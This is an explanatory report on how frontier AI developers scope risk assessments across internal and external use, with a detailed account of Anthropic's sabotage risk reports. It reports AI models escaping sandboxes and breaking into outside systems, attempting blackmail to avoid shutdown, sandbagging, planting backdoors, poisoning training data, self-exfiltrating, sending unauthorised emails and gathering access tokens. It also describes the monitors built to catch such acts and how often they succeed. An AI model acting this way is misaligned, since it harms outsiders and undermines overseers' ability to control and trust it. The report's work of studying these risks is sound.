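# What a frontier AI developer's risk assessment should cover: internal use and outside access

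## From testing to release: who can reach a model, and what developers report

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They publish analyses of the serious harm their models could do, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by corrupting the company's own research. These analyses differ in scope, meaning the models, users, stages and routes to harm they are meant to cover. Some cover only use by the company's own staff, while others also cover the risks that arise once customers, governments or rival developers can use the model.

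The choice matters because a model's surroundings can change over time even when the model does not. A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that computers use to produce text, code and commands for other software. Recent models often work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by running programs and reading the results. What an agent can do depends partly on its affordances, which are the access, tools and permissions it has in a given setting. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to compare models used inside a company with the versions that customers get. The internal and customer versions can have the same weights but pose quite different risks.

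### Five stages of exposure

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It helps to treat testing and limited release as separate stages, because the people with access and the safeguards differ. The stages overlap in practice, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment both during development and after release.

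During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, first using huge amounts of text and later through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the next adjustment. Normally only research staff and the company's automated systems can reach the model at this stage, but it may still have many tools. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI gives agents browsers, computer-use tools and code environments during training, but since October 2026 its frontier models in training have used a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet.

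The main safeguard here is containment in a sandbox, an isolated software environment that should let nothing out. But when OpenAI set AI agents to search for holes in the few outside connections it had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication, they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. So the people at risk during training include outsiders who own systems that an escaping agent can reach.

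Testers, mostly employees but also some outside specialists, look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They give the model whatever tools a test requires, and the usual safeguards may be left out on purpose. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request. The sandbox must then provide much of the protection. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares a failure at this stage to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an uninvolved company that hosts AI tools and data, during a test.

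Internal deployment is the use of a model for practical work by the company that built it, before or without release. It can last a long time. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it. The users may be the whole company, chosen teams or a few executives, and may also include other AI systems.

Models often get access to much more at this stage. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company therefore relies more on alignment (getting a model to act as its developer and users intend), system-level protections and live monitoring. Stix and colleagues sort the possible permissions into access, writing and execution. For example, a model might read the company's unpublished training methods, write code for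 its successor, and merge that code without waiting for a person to check it. They wrote in 2025, when there was almost no public evidence about what companies allowed. By June 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer, so at least the writing permission is no longer hypothetical.

Stix and colleagues also expected safeguards to be weaker inside the company, since safeguards often reduce capability and the commercial reasons for them apply mostly to customers. This prediction is based on incentives, and in practice companies can strengthen safeguards on internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, after which the company paused access and added monitoring. Internal deployment could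 harm the company itself, outsiders whose systems the model can reach and, later, the users of any successor whose training the model has corrupted.

External deployment begins when people or organisations outside the company can use the model. It often starts with a limited release to a few customers or partners, which lets the developer learn from their use and adjust its safeguards before widening access. The model works with the partner's tools on the partner's code and networks. The partner therefore controls much of what the model can access and do, and shares the risk with anyone it might use the model against.

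Developers rely partly on vetting and contracts to prevent misuse by selected customers, and may apply looser filters to them than to the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for exempting trusted users from its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Both defenders and attackers could use this ability, which is why some customers would want such a model early and a developer would want to hold it back.

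After general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, in a chat window or through an API, which lets other companies build it into their own products. Those companies decide what to connect it to, from nothing at all to a firm's entire email system. Public versions usually carry the fullest set of safeguards against misuse, including training to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitoring for abuse, and sometimes limits on running code or reaching the internet. The people at risk are the users and everyone they deal with. A failure too rare for a few thousand employees to encounter will occur regularly among many millions of users.

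### People who are neither inside nor outside

The stages suggest a wall with staff on one side and customers on the other. Several groups do not fit.

Outside evaluators are the clearest case of people who see more than any customer but less than an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four organisations will examine its models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can reach saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and Apollo's selection will include unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may interview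 and can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Anyone analysing "internal" risk has to decide whether to count such evaluators as insiders who might leak or misuse a model, as a safeguard against insiders, or as both.

Contractors who rate answers also make it hard to separate internal use from outside access. Developers pay them to compare or score a model's responses, then use the scores in training. A rater may work from home for another firm and still talk to a model months before its release. Anthropic lists contractors alongside employees, up to and including the chief executive, when it describes what guarding against insider misuse would take. According to Stix and colleagues, the outsiders who may use a model that is still officially internal also include government partners and artists in early-access programmes. Limited-release partners count as outside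 users because they are customers, but they too have a model that the public cannot get.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't switch the stolen copy off. Because the theft happens inside the company but the harm happens outside it, a risk assessment could reasonably cover theft under either internal or external use. Anthropic groups it with external use. For weapons risks, its policy calls for developers to show that neither their products nor stolen weights will make people much more dangerous. An intruder can also run hidden jobs on the company's own computers without taking the weights.

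In a rogue deployment, AI agents run without the knowledge or permission of the company whose computers they use. The computers might belong to the developer or to somebody else. This can happen without a human intruder, and the agents might have started as an ordinary internal deployment.

### Misalignment and misuse

Misalignment and misuse can each cause harm in all of these settings, whether inside the laboratory or among the public. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developer or user, and misuse is a person's deliberate harmful use of a model.

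A misaligned model inside the company could alter the code that researchers use for experiments or hide inconvenient results, as Transformer describes. Models used elsewhere could behave in the same way, but Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to be greatest for now in AI companies, where models can influence the training of their successors, and to spread later to models used in government. Misuse can also happen inside or outside the company. A customer might seek help with a weapon, but an employee has opportunities that no customer has. Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who tampers with training data so that a hidden loyalty to that employee persists from one model generation to the next. Their example combines misuse with misalignment, because one person's misuse produces a model that works against everyone else.

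Any tendency in a model's weights is present wherever the model is used, and anyone with access and a bad purpose can misuse it, whether inside or outside the company. The opportunities for harm differ, because insiders are few but may have unfiltered models and powerful permissions, while outsiders are many and usually face more restrictions. This does not mean that either side is safer. The evidence is also uneven, since unreleased models have taken harmful actions that nobody asked for, while the rogue employee Stix and colleagues describe is only hypothetical.

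A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what means and in what setting, such as a misaligned agent with write access to a developer's code. A risk pathway is one specific route to harm within a threat model. For example, that agent might plant a flaw in the system that monitors it. "Loss of control" is a broader category, which OpenAI defines as the risks that come from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

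### System cards, risk reports and the words "very low"

Developers publish two main kinds of document about the safety of their models. A system card accompanies a particular model and gives its test results and safety findings. A risk report is the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose, given its safeguards. The two share much of their material, but judging how likely a catastrophe is requires an argument about access, monitoring and motive in addition to test results such as a high score on a hacking test.

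Anthropic adopted the second kind of document because the first was becoming hard to rely on. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a separate sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

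Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers an internal model only if the company has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test automatically. Each report must set out the threat models, the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards and how well they work, and an overall assessment of the risk and whether the benefits justify it.

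OpenAI has proposed something similar to the risk report for an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration.

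Under Anthropic's policy, the verdict in a risk report is about absolute risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. (Marginal risk is how much one company's models add to the danger from everyone else's.) A report can therefore conclude that risk is "very low" even if the model could do terrible things in other hands. That verdict assumes that the monitoring and access limits work as described, and it holds for the models in use on the coverage date. It is also mostly the developer's own word. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's first 2026 version, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review. For now, its policy requires a full review when a report covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public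 version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic's board consults on changes to the policy, can also require an outside review of all or part of a report, though that review may stay private.

A risk estimate also applies only to the routes that the analysis covers. The total risk across all routes may be higher, so a low estimate for the covered routes does not set an upper limit on the total. A reader who sees "very low" without checking which users and stages the authors considered may take away a much stronger claim than they made.

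In 2025, Stix and colleagues complained that policymakers focused on external deployment and neglected internal deployment. By August 2026, OpenAI was saying in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Few would now argue for leaving internal use out of a risk assessment, but what should accompany it is still an open question. A developer has three options. It can publish an analysis of internal use only. It can cover internal and external use in one document, with a single verdict or one for each setting. Or it can write a separate document for each, on the same or different schedules, and state in each where evaluators, contractors, partners and thieves belong.

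## How a risk analysis decides which routes to harm to include

Whichever kind of document a developer writes, its staff have to choose which of the ways a model might lead to harm they will study. A model that can write code, search and plan works in too many places for anyone to list every route from its actions to a catastrophe.

Risk analysts usually work in five steps: they define the harm, list the settings in which the model acts, list the pathways to the harm in each setting, screen out the pathways that don't seem to need detailed study, and analyse the rest. Much of this method comes from older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI practice with general risk-management standards, which run from planning through identification, analysis and evaluation to mitigation. Analysts make most of their choices about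 scope during planning and identification, before they have estimated how likely any pathway is.

### From a harm to a list of pathways

The definition of the harm removes a great deal before anyone considers who can use the model. In Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company assessed its model Claude Opus 4 for sabotage risk, meaning the risk that misaligned actions by the model itself would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out harm that people cause on purpose with the model's help, and also milder faults such as flattering users. A footnote in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example of what this excludes: helping novices produce biological weapons. (METR tests frontier models and reviewed the analysis at Anthropic's request.)

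The word "contribute", by contrast, broadens the definition. Each of Anthropic's pathways ends in an intermediate outcome, such as corrupted safety research, that would make a later catastrophe more likely, and none ends in mass deaths. A definition that counted only direct damage would have excluded nearly everything in the document.

Developers should next list the settings in which a model will be used, but Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and give less systematic attention to affordances and the context of deployment. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frameworks written for external deployment may miss risks from internal use. Likewise, a list drawn up for internal use will miss dangers that arise only on a customer's network.

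Engineers have several structured ways to brainstorm pathways to harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For an AI agent that writes code, "no" might lead the team to ask what happens if nobody reviews a change, and "more" what happens if the agent has more permissions than its task requires. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is similar but looser. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team goes through a system element by element and considers how each could fail. To make a fishbone diagram, the team starts with an unwanted event and works back to its possible causes.

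Analysts can then write each pathway in a standard form. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates the hazard, the event and the consequence. For a model that sabotages software, the hazard might be its coding skill. The event might be that it plants a hidden flaw in a program that controls access to a network, and the consequence might be that someone finds the flaw and breaks in months later.

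Two kinds of diagram help to connect such steps. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards, showing which failures must happen together to cause it and which would be enough alone. An event tree starts with one failure and works forwards, branching each time a safety measure works or fails. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 study of nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the first large-scale use of both to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. The approach assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail, which is reasonable for pumps and valves but not for a model that operates in open-ended environments.

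Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to fix this weakness while keeping the method. They criticise current assessments for selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter. They propose going systematically through a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, asking what hazards each could create, and tracing pathways both forwards from the model and backwards from the damage. This should turn up routes that a list of familiar dangers would miss, but it can't guarantee a complete list. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

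### Four tests for shortening the list

A thorough search produces more pathways to harm than anyone can study in depth. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the pilot analysis of Opus 4 took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine pathways. Developers therefore screen the pathways they find, and four tests come up repeatedly.

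The most obvious test is the size of the harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed Claude Mythos Preview, gave priority to versions of the threat that could greatly increase the chance of major harm from later, more powerful AI, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. This test can miss serious harms if analysts look at each incident alone. A flaw that loses one customer a day's work would never pass, but the same flaw in thousands of companies might shut down hospitals. The more likely routes can also be the less harmful ones. In the pilot, the pathway Anthropic was least able to rule out was a deliberate leak of company secrets by the model, which was also the furthest from directly causing a catastrophe.

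Exposure is whether, and how often, the model will be in a position to cause the harm. Anthropic left external pathways out of its Mythos Preview assessment because only a small set of customers had the model. But the number of users is a crude measure of exposure. One customer who lets an agent change the software of a power grid may matter more than a million who ask it for recipes. The developer may also be wrong about who is using the model and under what conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors chatted with the model without those filters for eleven months. An analyst who had listed only staff and filtered customers would have missed them.

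A model's access and permissions can also rule pathways in or out. A model with no internet connection can't publish a company's secrets, and a model that can merge code is better placed to sabotage research than one that can only draft code. Anthropic used this test in 2025 to justify focusing on its models' use inside the company, where it expected them to get many of the most powerful permissions first and to be closest to large amounts of computing power.

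Analysts may describe the permissions they intended to give a model rather than the ones it actually has. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a misconfigured test environment had given its models access to the internet, where they broke into real computer systems. This test also rules out fewer pathways as models get more access. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it could not rely on limited affordances alone to rule out any of its pathways.

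The last test is whether one pathway can represent others. Anthropic called its list for Opus 4 "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each listed pathway would give fairly high assurance against catastrophic risk as a whole. It did not claim the list was complete, but it expected nearly all the risk in scope to pass through one of the listed outcomes or a similar one that the same safeguards would address.

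The last condition, that the same evidence would rule out both pathways, matters most for external use. Suppose a developer rules out code sabotage inside the company because it monitors its own agents. That pathway can then represent other kinds of sabotage under the same monitoring. It can't represent the same act on a customer's network, where the developer may see very little, even though the two pathways look almost identical. Good evidence that the model isn't inclined to sabotage anything would carry over much better.

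### Representative or exhaustive

Outside reviewers have accepted a representative list at least once, when METR agreed that finding low risk in each of nine pathways was sufficient reason to conclude that the overall risk of sabotage was low. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, are more sceptical of chosen scenarios because nobody has an objective test for when a set of them is sufficient. Even in cybersecurity, where analysts have long catalogued the steps of an attack, coverage is partial. For loss of control, there are no historical cases to check a list against.

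The total risk estimated from an incomplete list of pathways is only a lower bound, though Jackson and colleagues think it is still useful for finding the dominant pathways or comparing safeguards. It is much less useful for showing that risk stays below some limit, which requires an upper bound. A "very low" rating is a claim that risk stays below a limit, so it depends heavily on the argument that the list is representative.

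Long catalogues of AI risks help analysts notice gaps, but no one can write an exhaustive one. Ziosi and colleagues report a warning from earlier research that such catalogues can give a misleading sense of completeness. A partial remedy is for the developer to publish the risk models it decided not to prioritise, with dangerous details removed, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends. Outsiders could then object to specific exclusions instead of guessing what was excluded.

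### Multiplying the chances

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from the observation that a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. It assessed the two separately, using evidence about alignment for the attempt and evidence about monitoring and security for the success. To compare internal with external use, it helps to add a factor for exposure:

Risk of a pathway = chance the model is in the relevant setting × chance it attempts the harm × chance the attempt succeeds

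Each chance is estimated assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The second is the chance that a model already in the setting makes an attempt, and the third is the chance that the attempt succeeds. All three must refer to the same period, such as the six months until the next assessment. In a fault tree, the three factors would be conditions that must all hold, which is why they multiply. The pathways would be alternatives, and when their chances are this small, adding them closely approximates the chance that at least one leads to harm.

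In this invented example, an AI agent might plant a hidden flaw in important software. It already writes such software inside the company, so the chance that it has the opportunity there is 100%. There is a 20% chance that an outside customer with equally important software will give it the necessary access during the period assessed. The chance of an attempt is 1% in either setting, but an attempt is more likely to succeed at the customer because the customer monitors the agent less closely.

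| Pathway | In the setting | Attempts the harm | Succeeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| External use | 20% | 1% | 30% | 0.06% |
| External use, limited release | 1% | 1% | 30% | 0.003% |

With the 20% exposure, the total is 0.16%. An analysis of internal use alone would give 0.1%, which understates the total by 37.5%. If the developer instead sells the model to a few carefully chosen customers, and this cuts the external exposure to 1%, the external pathway's contribution falls to 0.003%. Leaving it out then lowers the total by about 3%, far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

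An internal-only analysis can therefore be reasonable at one date and badly incomplete a few months later, even if the model hasn't changed. At an exposure of one third, external risk would equal internal risk. If a general release made it certain that such a customer would connect the model, external risk would be 0.3%, three times the internal figure. The case for leaving out external use depends on the exposure in the first column, which is largely a business decision.

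### What the total leaves out

The same 1% appears in every row because the model is the same in every setting. That figure could be the chance that the model has a hidden goal that would make it attempt the sabotage in both settings. The total would then still be about 0.16%, but the chance that both attempts succeed would be 0.006%, a hundred times higher than if the attempts were unrelated. Two successes could do much more than twice the harm of one, for instance if the flaw inside the company disables the system that would have warned the customer.

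According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these links is laborious, because five inputs make ten possible pairs and ten inputs make 45. The arguments in published reports are linked too. Anthropic rested much of its case for Opus 4 on three general claims about the model, which supported the low risk estimates for most of the pathways. If one claim were wrong, several of those estimates would rise together.

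Nobody has good values for the inputs either. If the chance of an attempt in the invented example could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the total could be anywhere from 0.016% to 1.6%. The external share is 37.5% across that whole range, because the attempt rate is the same in both rows and cancels out. So an analyst may know very little about the total and still have a fair idea of whether an omission matters. But this works only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Anthropic has given a reason to doubt that, since it expects a goal such as self-preservation to be most salient inside the company that can retrain the model. The share also depends on the other inputs. It would be about 17% if the chance of success at the customer's site were 10%, and about 55% if that chance were 60%.

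Experience would ordinarily narrow such ranges, as when an insurer checks a model of flood risk against records of floods. But the catastrophes in these analyses have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. Without such records, small changes in the assumptions can change the result greatly. Anthropic declined to put a precise probability on sabotage by Opus 4, saying that it did not understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on one. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands for likelihood and severity, each perhaps ten times as wide as the one below.

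Bands are less likely than decimals to overstate precision, but they can hide the effect of scope. In the example, the internal-only figure and the full total both fall between 0.1% and 1%, so a report using that band would show the same result with or without external use. Words are coarser still. If "very low" meant anything under 1%, the total could grow sixfold and keep its label. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that its overall assessment of alignment risk was still "low" although the general release of Fable 5 had opened new pathways. That may well be correct, since a new pathway can add only a small risk, but a reader can't tell from the unchanged label. For Mythos Preview, the company had written "very low, but higher than for previous models", which at least shows the direction of the change.

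### Risks that no framework covers

Every screen described so far starts from catastrophe, and some people object to this. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Maynard (2026) compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He finds four filters that determine which risks stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: whether a risk is measurable, whether it is severe, whether it is auditable, and how much managing it would disadvantage a company against its competitors. Risks that are filtered out become "orphans", which may matter a great deal to society but which no framework commits anyone to act on.

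His main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a plan for managing the most serious risks from its models. It included persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version in April 2025. It said the framework was meant to prevent specified severe harms, which it now defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion did not meet that definition. The company said it would address such risks through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

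Maynard accepts that those responses were real but objects that they were discretionary, with no published thresholds and no prior commitment to act when a model crossed one. In May 2026, after California and the European Union had imposed new legal requirements, OpenAI restored the subject as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown, and attributes the change to regulators' influence on the list.

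Developers have a sensible reason to limit their frameworks to severe harms. A framework that can delay a release needs a threshold that people can recognise when a model reaches it, and people would soon stop taking the framework seriously if every complaint about a chatbot could trigger it. Anthropic also argues that the threat it chose could cause very large harm and raises problems that it will have to solve for other risks anyway. Harms that build up indirectly are harder to deal with. Anthropic includes research sabotage because it could contribute to a later catastrophe, even though falsifying an experiment does not directly kill anyone. Large-scale manipulation of voters could also contribute to a catastrophe, so a severity limit alone does not explain why only sabotage is on the list. Leaving manipulation to a separate policy may still be better, provided that the policy identifies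 who is responsible and what would make them act. OpenAI describes its current work on manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks.

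## Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6: reports that covered internal and external use

Anthropic's first two sabotage reports covered models that customers were already using. The pilot, published on 28 October 2025, assessed Claude Opus 4 and extended its conclusions to Opus 4.1. The second, published in February 2026, assessed Claude Opus 4.6. A separate company-wide risk report came out the same month. Both sabotage reports focused mainly on use inside the company but also included two risk pathways involving use by others.

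Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for later obligations, since Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would have required a report. They called it a risk report rather than a "safety case" because the second term might suggest they had shown that the risk was below a level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the risk they saw. They used evidence up to 20 August 2025 but left out most of what Anthropic had learned about Opus 4 since its release, so that the same argument could cover later models of similar ability.

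### What Anthropic means by sabotage

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage by its contribution to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 defines it more fully, as when a model with powerful affordances within an organisation uses them, on its own initiative, to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. The definition does not require intent, so an innocent mistake at a critical moment also counts.

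Both reports leave out misuse. They cover external use only in terms of what a misaligned model might do there, so they omit much of what people usually fear from a public release.

### The pilot's nine pathways

Four of the nine pathways involve damage to Anthropic's own research and code. In diffuse sandbagging, Opus 4 might deliberately perform below its ability across many safety research tasks by writing slightly worse code, proposing unpromising experiments or misdiagnosing bugs. No single instance would matter much. In targeted sabotage, the model would tamper with a few important experiments to reverse their results. It could also plant backdoors, hidden weaknesses in the company's software designed to be easy for later models to find but hard for staff. Since Anthropic uses Claude to write and edit training data, Opus 4 could also poison that data to give its successors a harmful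 goal.

In a fifth pathway, Opus 4 leaks internal messages, strategy documents or code onto the open internet. Anthropic counts this as a route to catastrophe only because it assumes that its work reduces the danger from AI on balance, and that anything that weakens the company therefore increases the danger.

In self-exfiltration, the model copies its weights, or another model's, to an outside server and then pays for or steals the computing power to keep running. This begins inside the company and continues outside it. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 never took the initiative to escape, even in staged situations that made escape look easy. But when testers told it that it was already running on an outside server with new instructions, it was very likely to carry on with those instructions and unlikely to report what had happened. In a persistent rogue internal deployment, an unmonitored copy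 of the model instead runs on Anthropic's own computers for more than a few days.

The last two pathways lie outside Anthropic. Claude might sabotage research at another AI developer with the resources to train frontier models, using any of the methods above. Or it might shape the information that reaches senior officials in a major government to push decisions in a direction that suited the model.

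The table gives the pilot's ratings. The last two columns show how much reassurance Anthropic took from evidence about the model's goals and from monitoring and similar safeguards.

| Pathway | Where it arises | Misaligned actions needed | Goals | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Inside | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Inside | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
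| Code backdoors for later models | Inside | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Inside | Moderate number, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Inside | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration | Both | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Inside | Moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak |
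| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Outside | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Decision sabotage in major governments | Outside | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

Much of what is in the other two columns follows from the middle one. To misbehave thousands of times in unrelated conversations, a model needs a goal that lasts between them, and Anthropic's tests had found no sign of one. If the misbehavior is difficult, the model will probably make mistakes, and somebody may notice.

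Anthropic supported this reasoning with three claims about Opus 4. First, the model made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. Second, it was poor at covering its tracks. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, Opus 4 could not stop mentioning the secret task in its extended thinking, the text in which it reasons before acting. Third, it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, although it might still do something clearly misaligned in rare situations. In some extreme staged scenarios, it had tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, but it was nearly always open about what it was doing.

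These claims help least with leaks, because a leak takes one simple act in one conversation, using information the model already has. Anthropic gave Opus 4 evidence of serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI company in 11 scenarios, with ten runs each, and the model leaked nothing. Anthropic still thought its methods were far from able to rule out a rare leak, and it considered a leak the most likely of the nine to cause a significant incident.

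### The pathway that disappeared

Anthropic listed eight pathways for Opus 4.6. The one missing is leaks, and the company gives no reason for dropping it.

Anthropic could reasonably have left out the leak pathway for either of two reasons. It had already said that a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways would, and a leak doesn't fit the new definition well, which is about tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. But Anthropic didn't explain the omission, and it had rated this pathway the least well mitigated. The overall verdict was "very low but not negligible" in both reports, although the second covered one pathway fewer.

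### The argument for Opus 4.6

Anthropic could no longer rely so heavily on the model's incompetence, because it described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The new argument therefore begins with the model's goals, particularly "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which a model would pursue consistently across many situations while trying to hide them. Anthropic distinguishes these from context-dependent misalignment, in which something unusual in one conversation triggers bad behaviour that doesn't carry over to others.

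The first of four claims is that Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce a model with coherent misaligned goals. Opus 4.5, a similar model, had been widely used inside and outside the company without warning signs. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 read the details of the reinforcement learning tasks and score how much each might reward a model for seeking power. No task scored above 18 out of 100, though the check failed to run on a small minority of tasks. Researchers who had deliberately tried to create misaligned models had also found it hard to make the misalignment coherent or subtle.

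The second claim is that Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 extensively and found no evidence of such goals. It did find that the model sometimes sent emails without permission and, in early internal use, aggressively collected authentication tokens, the digital keys that give access to other systems. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the model being too eager to complete its assigned task, not to a hidden purpose.

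The third claim, on which those findings depend, is that the model very probably couldn't fool its testers. When told to complete a secret side task in SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time with its reasoning visible to a monitor. If attempts were independent, a model with that success rate would succeed three times in a row about once in 170 tries. The result is therefore much more reassuring about a campaign of sabotage than about a single act.

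In its fourth claim, which links the model to the safeguards, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 can't do enough planning silently, or follow a long enough plan, to carry out ambitious sabotage under observation. Without writing out its reasoning, the model could solve only about half of the maths problems that take a person around three minutes. As evidence about longer work, Anthropic cited a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

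The safeguards included human review of code before it entered the company's shared codebases. Limits on outgoing network traffic made it harder to move the weights, and nobody could access the weights without a second employee's approval. For more than 90% of staff, another Claude model checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude produced in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The checker flagged around 10,000 items a week. Software filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The checker caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the whole process from the first flag to the human response.

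Anthropic then assessed the pathways one by one, asking how far the claims and safeguards dealt with each. Several ratings were lower than in the pilot. In 2025, for example, Anthropic estimated that sandbagging would at most triple the time needed for a particular safety experiment, because people still took part in all the critical work. For Opus 4.6, it raised this upper estimate to four times as long and downgraded human involvement from a moderate source of reassurance to a weak one.

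### Other developers and governments

Anthropic's argument about the two external pathways is easiest to judge using the three factors from the earlier formula: whether the model will be in the setting, will attempt harm there, and will succeed.

In the pilot report, Anthropic expected rival developers to use Claude mainly for tests or casual work, without the access needed for sabotage. Its terms of service also forbid using Claude to develop competing frontier models, although privacy limits how well the company can enforce this. By February 2026, Anthropic believed that major technology companies, in some cases including other frontier developers, would use Opus 4.6 substantially. It kept the point about its terms of service, no longer said that it expected only light use, and cut the rating for limited deployment from moderate to weak. It argued that governments adopt new technology slowly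 and that AI models lack a reputation for reliability. The rating for governments also fell, from strong to moderate.

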